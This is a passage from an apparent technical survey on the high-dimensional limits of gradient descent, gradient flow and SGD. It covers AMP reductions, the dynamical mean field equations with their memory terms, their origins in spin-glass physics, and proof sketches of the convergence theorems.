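Gradient descent has no correction term, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but one can run AMP alongside it and add back what AMP subtracts. *The estimation error of general first order methods* (Celentano, Montanari and Wu, 2020) proves that this works for every algorithm that alternates between multiplying by $X$ or $X^\top$ and applying Lipschitz functions to each row of the current and past vectors. This covers gradient descent, accelerated methods and proximal methods, which handle penalties such as the sum of absolute values.

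Suppose the method computes

$$v^{t+1}=X^\top F_t(u^1,\dots,u^t)+\widetilde F_t(v^1,\dots,v^t),$$

and that we have already written the earlier $u^s$ as functions of $b^1,\dots,b^s$ and the earlier $v^s$ as functions of $a^1,\dots,a^s$. Then $F_t(u^1,\dots,u^t)$ is some function $p^t$ of $b^1,\dots,b^t$. Use it as the next function in AMP. Because it depends on several past iterates, the correction now has one term for each of them, with a coefficient $\xi_{t,s}$ given by the average partial derivative:

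$$a^{t+1}=X^\top p^t-\sum_{s\le t}\xi_{t,s}\,q^s,\qquad \xi_{t,s}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial p_i^t}{\partial b_i^s}.$$

Solving for $X^\top p^t$ and substituting gives

$$v^{t+1}=a^{t+1}+\sum_{s\le t}\xi_{t,s}\,q^s+\widetilde F_t(v^1,\dots,v^t).$$

The right-hand side is a function of $a^1,\dots,a^{t+1}$, applied coordinate by coordinate. The step for $u^t$ is the same with $X$ in place of $X^\top$. In the limit, the coefficients are constants given by state evolution and the maps are Lipschitz, so the finite-time tuples of the original method also converge in $W_2$.

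Two steps of gradient descent make this concrete. Take squared loss, $\theta^0=0$, and labels $y$ that are pure noise with variance 1. The first step gives

$$\theta^1=\frac\eta\delta\,a^1,\qquad a^1=X^\top y,$$

and the entries of $a^1$ are Gaussian with variance $\delta$. The predictions on the training samples involve $Xa^1=XX^\top y$. AMP subtracts the returning part, which is $y$ itself, and leaves a vector $b^1=Xa^1-y$ whose entries are Gaussian with variance $\delta$ and independent of the labels. Therefore

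$$X\theta^1=\frac\eta\delta\,(y+b^1).$$

So each training prediction contains a fraction $\eta/\delta$ of its own label, although the labels are noise. For $\delta=2$ and $\eta=0.5$, the mean squared training error after one step is $0.75^2+0.25^2\cdot2=0.6875$. The prediction on a new sample doesn't contain that sample's label, so the error is $1+0.125=1.125$. Treating $X$ as fresh in the second multiplication would omit each label's contribution to its own prediction and give 1.125 for the training error too.

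For the second step, the residual is $p^1=y-X\theta^1=(1-\eta/\delta)\,y-(\eta/\delta)\,b^1$. Its derivative with respect to $b^1$ is $-\eta/\delta$, and averaging over $n=\delta d$ samples with weight $1/d$ gives $\xi_{1,1}=-\eta$. Hence $X^\top p^1=a^2-\eta a^1$, and

$$\theta^2=\theta^1+\frac\eta\delta X^\top p^1=\frac\eta\delta\big((1-\eta)\,a^1+a^2\big).$$

State evolution supplies the covariances: $a^1$ has variance 2, $a^2$ has variance $\delta\cdot0.6875=1.375$, and their covariance is $\delta(1-\eta/\delta)=1.5$. The mean square of the entries of $\theta^2$ is then

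$$\frac1{16}\Big(\frac14\cdot2+1.375+2\cdot\frac12\cdot1.5\Big)\approx0.211,$$

so the test error is 1.211. A direct calculation with the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ gives the same number. If the second step used a new dataset, $a^2$ would be independent of $a^1$ and have variance 2.25, and the test error would be 1.172. Reusing the data makes the two gradients fit the same noise, which adds about 0.04.

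Here the labels were independent of $X$. If they come from a true parameter $\theta^*$, as in $y=X\theta^*+w$, one can add $\theta^*$ to the parameter matrix as an extra column that stays fixed.

Celentano and colleagues (2020) used the reduction to find the best first-order method. Since every such method is a function of Gaussian iterates, finding the best one means choosing the best functions, and AMP with the posterior mean at each step is optimal. The regression algorithm above is an example, since shrinking by $1/(1+\tau_t^2)$ gives the posterior mean for a Gaussian prior. In that problem, in the limit of large $d$, no first-order method that starts without information about $\theta^*$ can get below an error of 0.556 with one multiplication by $X$ or $X^\top$, 0.446 with three, or 0.410 with five. Their proof uses an estimation problem on an infinite tree. *Statistically Optimal First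 Order Algorithms* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) gives a simpler proof without the tree and extends the result to functions that mix different coordinates.

One can also skip AMP and condition directly on the gradient iterates. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues, 2022) does this for discrete-time methods, including momentum, and for Gaussian data with correlated features. Without a correction, the known part of $X$ no longer cancels and stays in the equations as explicit memory terms. This makes the origin of the memory easier to see than in the change of variables, where the coefficients build up recursively. The route through AMP, however, can use any result proved about AMP, such as extensions to non-Gaussian matrices.

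In *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, Celentano and colleagues use AMP to analyze gradient flow. They divide the interval $[0,T]$ into steps of length $\eta$, which gives $T/\eta$ iterations, a number that stays fixed as $n$ and $d$ grow. State evolution therefore applies for each $\eta$, and they let $\eta$ go to zero only after taking the limit in $n$ and $d$. The order matters because the AMP theorem covers a fixed number of iterations and would not by itself allow the step size to shrink as the dimension grows.

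## The limit equations for gradient flow on a fixed dataset

State evolution follows gradient descent one step at a time. When the step size goes to zero, its covariances become functions of two times, the sums over past steps become integrals, and the result is the system of DMFT equations. Celentano and colleagues state and prove them for the flow

$$\dot\theta^t=-\theta^t\Lambda^t-\frac1\delta X^\top\ell_t(X\theta^t;z),$$

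in the proportional limit, with a fixed number $k$ of neurons. The symmetric $k\times k$ matrix $\Lambda^t$ can represent weight decay, and $z$ holds one random number per sample, independent of $X$. The function $\ell_t$ acts on each sample separately. It need not be the derivative of a loss, and it may change during training.

From here on, we consider one neuron with constant weight decay $\lambda$ and a fixed $\ell$. If we train the neuron $\varphi(\theta^\top x)$ to fit pure-noise labels $z$ under the squared loss, then $\ell(r;z)=(\varphi(r)-z)\varphi'(r)$. The paper gives this example with the opposite sign, which would make the loss increase. We cover labels that depend on the data later.

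### The system for one neuron

The unknowns are a process $\theta^t$ for a typical coordinate and a process $r^t$ for the prediction on a typical training sample:

$$\dot\theta^t=-(\lambda+\Gamma^t)\,\theta^t-\int_0^tR_\ell(t,s)\,\theta^s\,ds+u^t,$$

$$r^t=w^t-\frac1\delta\int_0^tR_\theta(t,s)\,\ell(r^s;z)\,ds .$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $z$ have the limiting distributions of the initial coordinates and of the noise. The forcing terms $u$ and $w$ are Gaussian processes with mean zero, independent of each other and of $\theta^0$ and $z$, with

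$$\mathbb E[u^tu^s]=\frac1\delta C_\ell(t,s),\qquad \mathbb E[w^tw^s]=C_\theta(t,s).$$

The remaining functions are deterministic averages over the two processes:

$$C_\theta(t,s)=\mathbb E[\theta^t\theta^s],\qquad C_\ell(t,s)=\mathbb E[\ell(r^t;z)\,\ell(r^s;z)],\qquad \Gamma^t=\mathbb E[\ell'(r^t;z)],$$

$$R_\theta(t,s)=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial\theta^t}{\partial u^s}\Big],\qquad R_\ell(t,s)=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial\ell(r^t;z)}{\partial w^s}\Big]\quad(s<t).$$

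Differentiating the first two equations with respect to the forcing gives equations for the derivatives:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial\theta^t}{\partial u^s}=-(\lambda+\Gamma^t)\frac{\partial\theta^t}{\partial u^s}-\int_s^tR_\ell(t,s')\frac{\partial\theta^{s'}}{\partial u^s}\,ds',\qquad \frac{\partial\theta^s}{\partial u^s}=1,$$

$$\frac{\partial\ell(r^t;z)}{\partial w^s}=-\frac1\delta\,\ell'(r^t;z)\Big(R_\theta(t,s)\,\ell'(r^s;z)+\int_s^tR_\theta(t,s')\frac{\partial\ell(r^{s'};z)}{\partial w^s}\,ds'\Big).$$

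Each of the five functions has a counterpart in a large finite system.

| Function | Counterpart at finite $n$ and $d$ |
| --- | --- |
| $C_\theta(t,s)$ | $\frac1d\sum_j\theta_j^t\theta_j^s$ |
| $C_\ell(t,s)$ | $\frac1n\sum_i\ell(r_i^t;z_i)\,\ell(r_i^s;z_i)$ |
| $\Gamma^t$ | $\frac1n\sum_i\ell'(r_i^t;z_i)$, the average curvature of the loss |
| $R_\theta(t,s)$ | Average change in a coordinate at time $t$ per unit of a brief push on the same coordinate at time $s$ |
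| $R_\ell(t,s)$ | Average change in $\ell(r_i^t;z_i)$ per unit of a brief push on the same sample's prediction at time $s$ |

The dimension appears nowhere in the system. With $k$ neurons, the processes take values in $\mathbb R^k$ and the functions are $k\times k$ matrices.

The equation for $\theta^t$ is linear, even when the neuron and the loss are not. Its solution is

$$\theta^t=R_\theta(t,0)\,\theta^0+\int_0^tR_\theta(t,s)\,u^s\,ds ,$$

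a multiple of the starting value plus a Gaussian. If training starts from zero or from Gaussian weights, the histogram of the coordinates should therefore be close to a Gaussian at every fixed time. The training predictions follow a nonlinear equation and are in general not Gaussian.

### Where the memory term comes from

The equations are easier to understand if we consider adding one coordinate to the system. Call it coordinate 0, and let its column of data be $x_{10},\dots,x_{n0}$. The old system does not depend on this column. Let $\mathring r_i^t$ be the old system's prediction on sample $i$.

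The new coordinate shifts each prediction by $x_{i0}\theta_0^t$, which is only of order $1/\sqrt d$, so a first-order expansion is enough. The shift also changes the training of the old coordinates, and this affects later predictions. Let $R_{ii'}(t,s)$ be the effect on $\ell(r_i^t;z_i)$ of a brief unit push on the prediction for sample $i'$ at an earlier time $s$. Then

$$\ell(r_i^t;z_i)\approx\ell(\mathring r_i^t;z_i)+\ell'(\mathring r_i^t;z_i)\,x_{i0}\theta_0^t+\int_0^t\sum_{i'}R_{ii'}(t,s)\,x_{i'0}\theta_0^s\,ds .$$

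To get the force on coordinate 0, multiply by $-x_{i0}/\delta$ and sum over the samples.

- The first term gives $-\frac1\delta\sum_ix_{i0}\,\ell(\mathring r_i^t;z_i)$. The column is independent of the old predictions, so this sum is approximately Gaussian. Its covariance between times $t$ and $s$ is $\frac1{\delta^2d}\sum_i\ell(\mathring r_i^t;z_i)\ell(\mathring r_i^s;z_i)$, which tends to $C_\ell(t,s)/\delta$. This is the forcing $u^t$.
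- The second gives $-\frac1\delta\sum_ix_{i0}^2\,\ell'(\mathring r_i^t;z_i)\,\theta_0^t$, which tends to $-\Gamma^t\theta_0^t$. It is the immediate self-interaction from the previous section.
- In the third, the $n$ terms with $i=i'$ contain $x_{i0}^2\approx1/d$ and add up to $-\int_0^tR_\ell(t,s)\,\theta_0^s\,ds$. The roughly $n^2$ terms with $i\ne i'$ have random signs. Since $R_{ii'}$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$ for them, their sum is also only of order $1/\sqrt d$.

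Adding a sample works the same way. If we don't train on the new sample, its prediction is $\sum_jx_{0j}\theta_j^t$, with $x_{0j}$ independent of the parameters. This is Gaussian with covariance $C_\theta$, so it is $w^t$. Training on the sample adds $-\frac1\delta x_{0j}\,\ell(r_0^s;z_0)$ to the velocity of coordinate $j$ at each time $s$, which moves the coordinate by $R_\theta(t,s)$ times that amount by time $t$. Summing $x_{0j}$ times these displacements, and using $\sum_jx_{0j}^2\approx1$, gives the memory term in the equation for $r^t$.

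So $w^t$ is the prediction on a test sample, and the training prediction $r^t$ differs from it by the sample's influence on its own prediction. For squared loss, a linear neuron, no weight decay, $\theta^0=0$ and noise labels of variance 1, the equation gives $r^t\approx w^t+(t/\delta)z$ at small $t$. The coefficient $t/\delta$ is the continuous version of the fraction $\eta/\delta$ that appeared after one step of gradient descent. To leading order, the mean squared training error falls by $2t/\delta$ and the test error rises by $t^2/\delta$. At $\delta=2$ and $t=0.1$ these changes are 0.1 and 0.005, so nearly all of the early drop in training error on noise labels comes from each sample's influence on its own prediction.

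The same reasoning explains the equation for $\partial\ell/\partial w$. A unit push on one prediction at time $s$ changes $\ell$ by $\ell'(r^s;z)$. This moves all the coordinates, which changes the prediction at time $t$ by $-\frac1\delta R_\theta(t,s)\,\ell'(r^s;z)$. The integral adds the effects of further feedback between the prediction and the coordinates. For short delays $R_\ell$ is therefore negative, and $-\int R_\ell\theta^s ds$ pushes the coordinate back towards its recent values. If a coordinate has been positive for a while, the others have shifted to compensate for its effect on the predictions, so the loss gradient now pulls it less strongly towards zero.

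For squared loss and a linear neuron one can check this without any limit theorem. A push on the parameters at time 0 decays as $e^{-tX^\top X/\delta}$, so $R_\theta(t,0)$ should be the limit of the average diagonal entry of this matrix. Since $\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}X^\top X\to\delta$ and $\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}(X^\top X)^2\to\delta^2+\delta$, that entry is

$$1-t+\Big(1+\frac1\delta\Big)\frac{t^2}2+\dots$$

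The memory term supplies exactly the missing $1/\delta$ through $R_\ell$, which starts at $-1/\delta$. Without the memory term, the equations would give $e^{-t}$.

The equation for a single coordinate needs memory because the other coordinates carry the effects of its past values, even though the future of the full parameter vector depends only on its current value and the data. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) derives the same structure for linear dynamics with one symmetric Gaussian matrix, where a single site is driven by noise correlated in time and by delayed feedback through the response function. In that case, the response function is directly related to the semicircle law for the matrix's eigenvalues.

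### When there is much more data than parameters

As $\delta$ grows at fixed time, both memory terms shrink like $1/\delta$, and the forcing $u$, whose variance is $C_\ell/\delta$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt\delta$. What remains is

$$\dot\theta^t=-(\lambda+\Gamma^t)\,\theta^t,\qquad r^t=w^t .$$

Celentano and colleagues obtain this system in another way. They replace the gradient by its expectation over Gaussian data independent of the parameters. By Stein's lemma,

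$$\frac1\delta\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[x_{ij}\,\ell(x_i^\top\theta;z_i)\big]=\frac1{\delta d}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell'(x_i^\top\theta;z_i)\big]\,\theta_j=\Gamma\,\theta_j .$$

The curvature term is thus the population gradient, and the rest of the system describes the effect of a finite dataset. With finite data, the gradient fluctuates around its expectation, and training repeatedly uses the same fluctuations.

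The noise and memory corrections shrink at different rates as the number of samples per dimension, $\delta$, grows. For squared loss and labels that are unit-variance noise, starting from zero, $u^0$ has standard deviation $1/\sqrt\delta$ and the memory kernel has initial size $1/\delta$. Increasing $\delta$ from 2 to 200 reduces the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.071 and the initial kernel size from 0.5 to 0.005. An individual coordinate therefore still moves noticeably at random when the memory effect is negligible. The test error depends on the noise only through its covariance, so both corrections to the test error are of order $1/\delta$.

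### Adding a target parameter

When labels come from a true parameter, as in $y=X\theta^*+z$, they depend on $X$. Adding $\theta^*$ to the parameter matrix as fixed columns, as in the previous section, makes the labels a function of the enlarged predictions $(X\theta^t,X\theta^*)$ and independent noise, so the original theorem applies.

For one neuron, $\ell$ becomes a function $\ell(r,w^*;z)$, where $w^*$ is the limit of a sample's target prediction $x_i^\top\theta^*$. The pair $(w^t,w^*)$ is Gaussian with $\mathbb E[w^tw^*]=\mathbb E[\theta^t\theta^*]$ and $\mathbb E[(w^*)^2]=\mathbb E[(\theta^*)^2]$. The coordinate equation gains one term:

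$$\dot\theta^t=-(\lambda+\Gamma^t)\,\theta^t-\int_0^tR_\ell(t,s)\,\theta^s\,ds-R_\ell(t,*)\,\theta^*+u^t,\qquad R_\ell(t,*)=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial\ell(r^t,w^*;z)}{\partial w^*}\Big].$$

This derivative includes the indirect effect of $w^*$ on $r^t$ through earlier training. The term comes from the same calculation as before. The true value of coordinate 0 shifts the target prediction on sample $i$ by $x_{i0}\theta_0^*$, and this shift enters the coordinate's gradient through the factor $x_{i0}$. In linear regression $\ell=r-w^*-z$, so at the start of training $R_\ell(0,*)=-1$ and the new term pulls $\theta^t$ towards $\theta^*$ with strength one. With unlimited data $R_\ell(t,*)$ stays at $-1$, and without weight decay the equation becomes $\dot\theta^t=-(\theta^t-\theta^*)$.

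### Origins in spin glasses

Physicists derived equations of this kind for spin glasses long before anyone applied them to learning. A spin glass is a magnet in which random interactions favour alignment for some pairs of spins and opposition for others. In the early 1980s Sompolinsky and Zippelius described its relaxation using a single typical spin with correlated noise and memory. In 1993 Crisanti, Horner and Sommers, and separately Cugliandolo and Kurchan, studied the spherical $p$-spin model, where the correlation and response functions satisfy closed equations, so one does not need the single-spin process. This simplification does not work for a nonlinear neuron, because $C_\ell$, $R_\ell$ and $\Gamma$ are averages of nonlinear functions of $r^t$.

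Ben Arous and Guionnet gave the first proofs in the 1990s, for Langevin dynamics (gradient flow with Brownian noise) in versions of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. They estimated the probability that the empirical distribution of the spins' paths is far from its limit. The title of Guionnet's 1997 paper on these dynamics includes the phrase "propagation of chaos". Ben Arous, Dembo and Guionnet later proved the equations of Cugliandolo and Kurchan using Girsanov's formula, which compares the laws of diffusions with different drifts. According to Celentano and colleagues, all these proofs rely essentially on the noise, which gradient flow lacks.

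The closest forerunner of the equations for learning is in physics, where Agoritsas, Biroli and colleagues (2017) derived them by the dynamical cavity method in *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model*. This method is the argument that adds a coordinate and a sample. Until recently, mathematicians reached the same equations by other methods. Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues (2026) turned the physicists' argument into a proof in *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method*.

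The proof expands each $\theta_j^t$ in the prediction $\sum_jx_{ij}\theta_j^t$ in the single matrix entry $x_{ij}$, around its value when that entry is zero. The zeroth-order terms sum to the Gaussian $w^t$ and the first-order terms to the memory. The second-order remainder is of order $1/\sqrt d$, because $x_{ij}^3$ is of order $d^{-3/2}$ and there are $d$ terms. Bounding the derivatives is the hard part. Coordinate $j$ responds at order one to the entry $x_{ij}$ in its own column but only at order $1/\sqrt d$ to an entry $x_{ij'}$ in another column. This distinction is necessary to show that the zeroth-order sum is Gaussian. In AMP the correction cancels the first-order term, so the same expansion covers both AMP and gradient descent.

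Dandi and colleagues study a fixed number of discrete steps with Lipschitz update functions. They prove convergence in probability for averages of Lipschitz functions of the whole tuple, which is a little weaker than convergence in $W_2$. For smooth update functions, they also show directly that the covariance between smooth functions of two different coordinates' histories tends to zero.

### What the theorems state

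The two theorems of Celentano and colleagues share three assumptions. The entries of $\sqrt d\,X$ are independent draws from one sub-Gaussian distribution (one whose tails decay at least as fast as a Gaussian's) with mean 0 and variance 1. The function $\ell_t(r;z)$ and its first derivatives in $r$ and $t$ are Lipschitz in $r$ and $t$, with a constant that does not depend on $z$. The matrix $\Lambda^t$ is symmetric, bounded and Lipschitz in $t$.

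**Existence and uniqueness.** If $\mathbb E\|\theta^0\|^2$ is finite and $\mathbb E\|\ell_t(0;z)\|^2$ is bounded over all $t$, the DMFT system has a solution for all times. The solution is unique among those for which $C_\theta$ and $R_\theta$ are bounded on every bounded time interval. The correlation and response functions grow at most exponentially, and $\theta^t$ has continuous paths.

**Convergence.** Let $n,d\to\infty$ with $n/d\to\delta\in(0,\infty)$. Let $\theta^0$ and $z$ be independent of $X$, and let their empirical distributions converge weakly together with their second moments, which are finite in the limit. Then for every fixed $T$,

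$$\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d\delta_{\theta_j^{[0,T]}}\;\longrightarrow\;\operatorname{Law}\big(\theta^{[0,T]}\big),\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_{(z_i,\,r_i^{[0,T]})}\;\longrightarrow\;\operatorname{Law}\big(z,r^{[0,T]}\big)$$

weakly, in probability, where $\theta_j^{[0,T]}$ is the whole trajectory of row $j$ up to time $T$.

If the entries of $X$ are Gaussian, averages over finite-time tuples also converge for continuous functions that grow at most quadratically, which is equivalent to $W_2$ convergence of their empirical distribution. Weak convergence alone does not guarantee that $\frac1d\sum_j\theta_j^t\theta_j^s$ tends to $C_\theta(t,s)$, so the stronger convergence matters for interpreting the equations.

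The restriction to Gaussian data came from the AMP theorems available at the time. Nishiyama and Imaizumi use a later one. With their noise parameter set to zero, their theorem gives $W_2$ convergence of finite-time tuples under gradient flow for data with any independent sub-Gaussian entries. However, it requires stronger assumptions. The second derivatives of $\ell$ must be Lipschitz too, and the starting values and the noise must converge in Wasserstein distance of every order.

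The Lipschitz condition rules out more than it may seem to. For a single neuron with squared loss,

$$\ell'(r;z)=\varphi'(r)^2+(\varphi(r)-z)\,\varphi''(r),$$

which is unbounded in $z$ unless $\varphi$ is linear. Taken literally, the theorem therefore covers a tanh neuron with bounded label noise but not with Gaussian label noise. A ReLU neuron fails because $\varphi'$ jumps, and a quadratic neuron with squared loss because $\ell$ grows like $r^3$. Binary labels of the form $\operatorname{sign}(x^\top\theta^*+z)$ jump as a function of the target prediction. Nishiyama and Imaizumi use the equations for logistic regression with such labels anyway, and say that this step is heuristic.

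### The proof

The first step replaces the flow by gradient descent with step size $\eta$, with an error that is small uniformly in $d$. With high probability the largest singular value of $X$ is close to $1+\sqrt\delta$, so the velocity is Lipschitz in $\theta$ with a constant that does not grow with $d$. Each descent step introduces an error of order $\eta^2\sqrt d$ in the parameter vector. Over $T/\eta$ steps these errors add up to order $\eta\sqrt d$, which is a root-mean-square error of order $\eta$ per coordinate. Pairing each coordinate with its discretised version bounds the $W_2$ distance between the two empirical distributions by the same order.

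The second step writes gradient descent as AMP plus post-processing, as in the previous section, and applies state evolution at fixed $\eta$. With $t_i=i\eta$, a typical coordinate then satisfies

$$\theta^{t_{i+1}}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta^{t_i}+\eta\Big(u^{t_i}-\Gamma^{t_i}\theta^{t_i}-\sum_{j<i}\xi_{i,j}\,\theta^{t_j}\Big),$$

where $\xi_{i,j}$ is the AMP correction coefficient for times $t_i$ and $t_j$. The coefficients with $j<i$ are $\eta R_\ell(t_i,t_j)$, so the sum turns into the memory integral as $\eta\to0$. The coefficient with $j=i$ does not shrink with $\eta$. It is $\Gamma^{t_i}$, which is why the curvature term stands outside the integral. For gradient descent with a fixed step size, this discrete system is itself the answer. The equations that Gerbelot and colleagues obtain by conditioning on the gradient iterates likewise match a discretisation of the physicists' equations.

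The third step lets $\eta$ go to zero. The discrete system has a unique solution because each time step determines the next, but the continuous system needs a proof of existence and uniqueness. Given a triple $(C_\ell,R_\ell,\Gamma)$, we solve the coordinate equation, compute $C_\theta$ and $R_\theta$, and substitute them into the prediction equation to compute a new triple. A solution of the DMFT system is a fixed point of this map.

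To show that there is exactly one, Celentano and colleagues measure the distance between two triples with a weight $e^{-\lambda_0t}$ on the discrepancy at time $t$. The benefit is visible in the simplest case. If $|f(s)|\le De^{\lambda_0s}$, then

$$\Big|\int_0^tf(s)\,ds\Big|\le\frac D{\lambda_0}\,e^{\lambda_0t},$$

so in the weighted distance integration divides errors by $\lambda_0$. The coordinate equation integrates its inputs over time, and for large $\lambda_0$ this half of the loop shrinks distances by as large a factor as one likes. The prediction equation can enlarge them, but only by a factor that does not depend on $\lambda_0$. With $\lambda_0$ large enough, one pass around the loop at least halves the distance between any two triples. Repeating the loop from any admissible guess therefore converges to a single solution.

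The halving also controls the discretisation. Let $Y$ be the continuous solution and $Y^\eta$ the discrete one. The continuous loop leaves $Y$ unchanged and changes $Y^\eta$ by at most some $h(\eta)$ that tends to zero with $\eta$. Hence

$$\operatorname{dist}(Y,Y^\eta)\le\tfrac12\operatorname{dist}(Y,Y^\eta)+h(\eta),$$

and the distance is at most $2h(\eta)$. Combining the three steps gives convergence at any finite list of times. A bound on how fast individual trajectories can vary supplies the tightness needed for whole paths.

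### Noise, adaptation and a measurable response

Fan and colleagues extended this proof to a system that interacts in two ways at once. In linear regression with $y=X\theta^*+\varepsilon$, suppose that the true coefficients are draws from a distribution $g(\cdot,\alpha^*)$ with an unknown parameter $\alpha^*$. One can try to learn this parameter while sampling the coefficients:

$$d\theta_j^t=\Big[-\beta\big(X^\top(X\theta^t-y)\big)_j+s(\theta_j^t,\hat\alpha^t)\Big]dt+\sqrt2\,db_j^t,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\hat\alpha^t=\mathcal G\Big(\hat\alpha^t,\frac1d\sum_j\delta_{\theta_j^t}\Big).$$

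The first equation is Langevin dynamics for the posterior of the coefficients under the current guess $\hat\alpha^t$ when $\beta$ is one over the noise variance and $s=\partial_\theta\log g$. The second equation can adjust the guess to make the current coefficients more likely. The coordinates interact through their empirical distribution, like neurons in a wide network, and pairwise through the fixed matrix $X$.

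In the limit, a typical coordinate follows

$$d\theta^t=\Big[-\delta\beta(\theta^t-\theta^*)+s(\theta^t,\alpha^t)+\int_0^tR_\eta(t,s)(\theta^s-\theta^*)\,ds+u^t\Big]dt+\sqrt2\,db^t,$$

where $\alpha^t$ is deterministic and solves the second equation with the law of $\theta^t$ in place of the empirical distribution. (The kernel $R_\eta$ has the opposite sign to $R_\ell$ above.) Since $s$ may be nonlinear, the coordinates need not be Gaussian. For sub-Gaussian data and any fixed $T$, Fan and colleagues prove that the path of $\hat\alpha^t$ converges uniformly to $\alpha^t$ almost surely, alongside the $W_2$ convergence of the coordinates' whole paths. Their conditions on the starting values, the true coefficients and the noise are stricter than those of Celentano and colleagues: the limiting distributions need exponentially decaying tails, and the empirical ones must converge in Wasserstein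 distance of every order.

Their second result concerns the response functions. Convergence of finite-time tuples in $W_2$ already implies that the measured correlations converge, because a correlation is an average over one run. A response compares a run with a push to a run without one, so no theorem about the coordinates of a single run can describe it. Celentano and colleagues define $\partial\theta^t/\partial u^s$ as the solution of its equation and do not prove that it is actually that derivative.

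Fan and colleagues define the response in the finite system. Add a small force $\epsilon h(t)$ to the drift of coordinate $j$, hold the data and the starting values fixed, and average over the Brownian noise. To first order in $\epsilon$, the mean of $\theta_j^t$ changes by

$$\epsilon\int_0^tR_{jj}(t,s)\,h(s)\,ds .$$

They prove that $\frac1d\sum_jR_{jj}(t,s)$ converges almost surely to the $R_\theta(t,s)$ of the limit equations, and that the same holds for the residuals. The proof is a rigorous version of the cavity calculation with one coordinate left out. Because of this convergence, one can measure the response function in a simulation. It also lets them extend to the limit the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates responses to correlations in equilibrium. In a companion paper they use this to study how $\hat\alpha^t$ behaves at long times.

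Perturbing one coordinate also changes $\hat\alpha^t$, and through it the drift of every coordinate. Fan and colleagues note that the limiting response function is the same if $\hat\alpha^t$ is replaced by the deterministic $\alpha^t$. One coordinate is only a fraction $1/d$ of the empirical distribution, so the effect of the perturbation on that coordinate through $\hat\alpha^t$ vanishes in the limit.

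## What minibatch sampling adds to the limit

Gradient flow uses all $n$ samples at every moment. SGD picks a new random batch $S$ of $\kappa$ samples for each update,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\Big(\frac1\kappa\sum_{i\in S}x_i\,\ell(x_i^\top\theta;z_i)+\frac\lambda d\,\theta\Big).$$

One might expect the randomness of the batches to average out over thousands of updates. Whether it does depends on the learning rate $\eta$.

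An epoch consists of $n/\kappa$ updates, and each includes a given sample with probability $\kappa/n$. The number of times SGD uses the sample in one epoch is therefore random with mean 1, and for small batches it is nearly Poisson. In a typical epoch SGD skips 37% of the samples, uses 37% once and uses 26% at least twice, and these percentages do not change as $n$ grows.

Since $x_i$ has squared length about 1, a single update that includes sample $i$ changes the prediction $r_i$ on that sample by about $-\tau\,\ell(r_i;z_i)$, where $\tau=\eta/\kappa$. If the learning rate is comparable to the batch size, this is a jump of order one. Each coordinate of $\theta$ changes by only about $\tau\sqrt{\kappa/d}$ per update, but over the $n/\kappa$ updates of an epoch, these changes, which have random signs, add up to about $\tau\sqrt\delta$, which is also of order one.

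In a wide network with a fixed step size, the same sample affects all neurons, which keeps their empirical distribution random. Here the same batch also affects every coordinate, but it affects coordinate $j$ through that coordinate's own data entries $x_{ij}$, whose signs are independent across coordinates. The noise therefore does not push the coordinates in a common direction, and their empirical distribution can still have a deterministic limit.

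### The limit for SGD

Fan and Wang let $\kappa$ and $\eta$ both grow in proportion to $n^\alpha$ for any fixed $0\le\alpha<1$. When $\alpha=0$, the batch size is constant. They follow training for a fixed number of epochs while $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion to each other.

Consider one neuron, and let $s_1<s_2<\dots$ be the times, in epochs, at which SGD picks a typical sample. In the limit these times form a Poisson process with rate 1, independent of the data. The prediction on the sample follows

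$$r^t=w^t-\tau\sum_{s_k\le t}R_\theta(t,s_k)\,\ell(r^{s_k-};z),$$

where $r^{s-}$ is the prediction just before time $s$. As for gradient flow, the Gaussian process $w^t$ is the prediction the model would make if it did not train on this sample. Each pick adds a correction $-\tau\ell$, and the response function $R_\theta$ describes how much of that correction is left after further training. The gradient-flow equation has an integral over all past times in place of this sum.

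The drift of a coordinate keeps its earlier form. The forcing changes, because a sample's total contribution now depends on how often SGD has picked it. By time $t$ the forcing has moved the coordinate by a Gaussian amount $U^t$ with

$$\mathbb E[U^tU^s]=\delta\,\mathbb E[A^tA^s],\qquad A^t=\tau\sum_{s_k\le t}\ell(r^{s_k-};z).$$

Suppose training starts from zero with squared loss and pure-noise labels of variance 1. At small $t$, $A^t$ is close to $-\tau N^tz$, where $N^t$ is the number of times the sample has been picked. Since $\mathbb E[(N^t)^2]=t+t^2$, the variance of a coordinate grows like $\delta\tau^2t$ to leading order. Gradient flow replaces $N^t$ by its mean $t$, so the variance is $\delta\tau^2t^2$. After a tenth of an epoch, the variance under SGD is about ten times as large as under gradient flow.

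A variance proportional to $t$ means that $U^t$ is as rough as Brownian motion and has no velocity. The response of $\ell$ to a push on the prediction is also harder to define than for gradient flow. A push on a sample's prediction changes the gradient only if it occurs when that sample is picked, so pushes at other times have no later effect. Fan and Wang therefore define the response as an operator that takes a whole path of pushes and returns the expected change in $\ell$.

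The limiting equations have a unique solution on every bounded time interval, and the finite-time tuples of coordinates and of predictions converge to this solution in $W_2$ almost surely. This theorem requires the function $\ell$ to be twice continuously differentiable with bounded first and second derivatives. Since $\ell$ itself may grow linearly, the theorem covers linear regression.

The theorem assumes that SGD draws each batch independently of the previous ones. Training code often shuffles the dataset instead and uses every sample exactly once per epoch, so the Poisson counts are wrong. According to Fan and Wang, their techniques extend to other schemes, such as going through the data in a fixed order, but the limit would be different and usually more complicated.

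### Why the batch size drops out

The exponent $\alpha$ does not appear in the limit. One reason is that the jump size $\tau=\eta/\kappa$ tends to a constant for every $\alpha$. The other concerns how many times each sample is picked. These counts are not exactly independent, because samples in the same batch are picked together.

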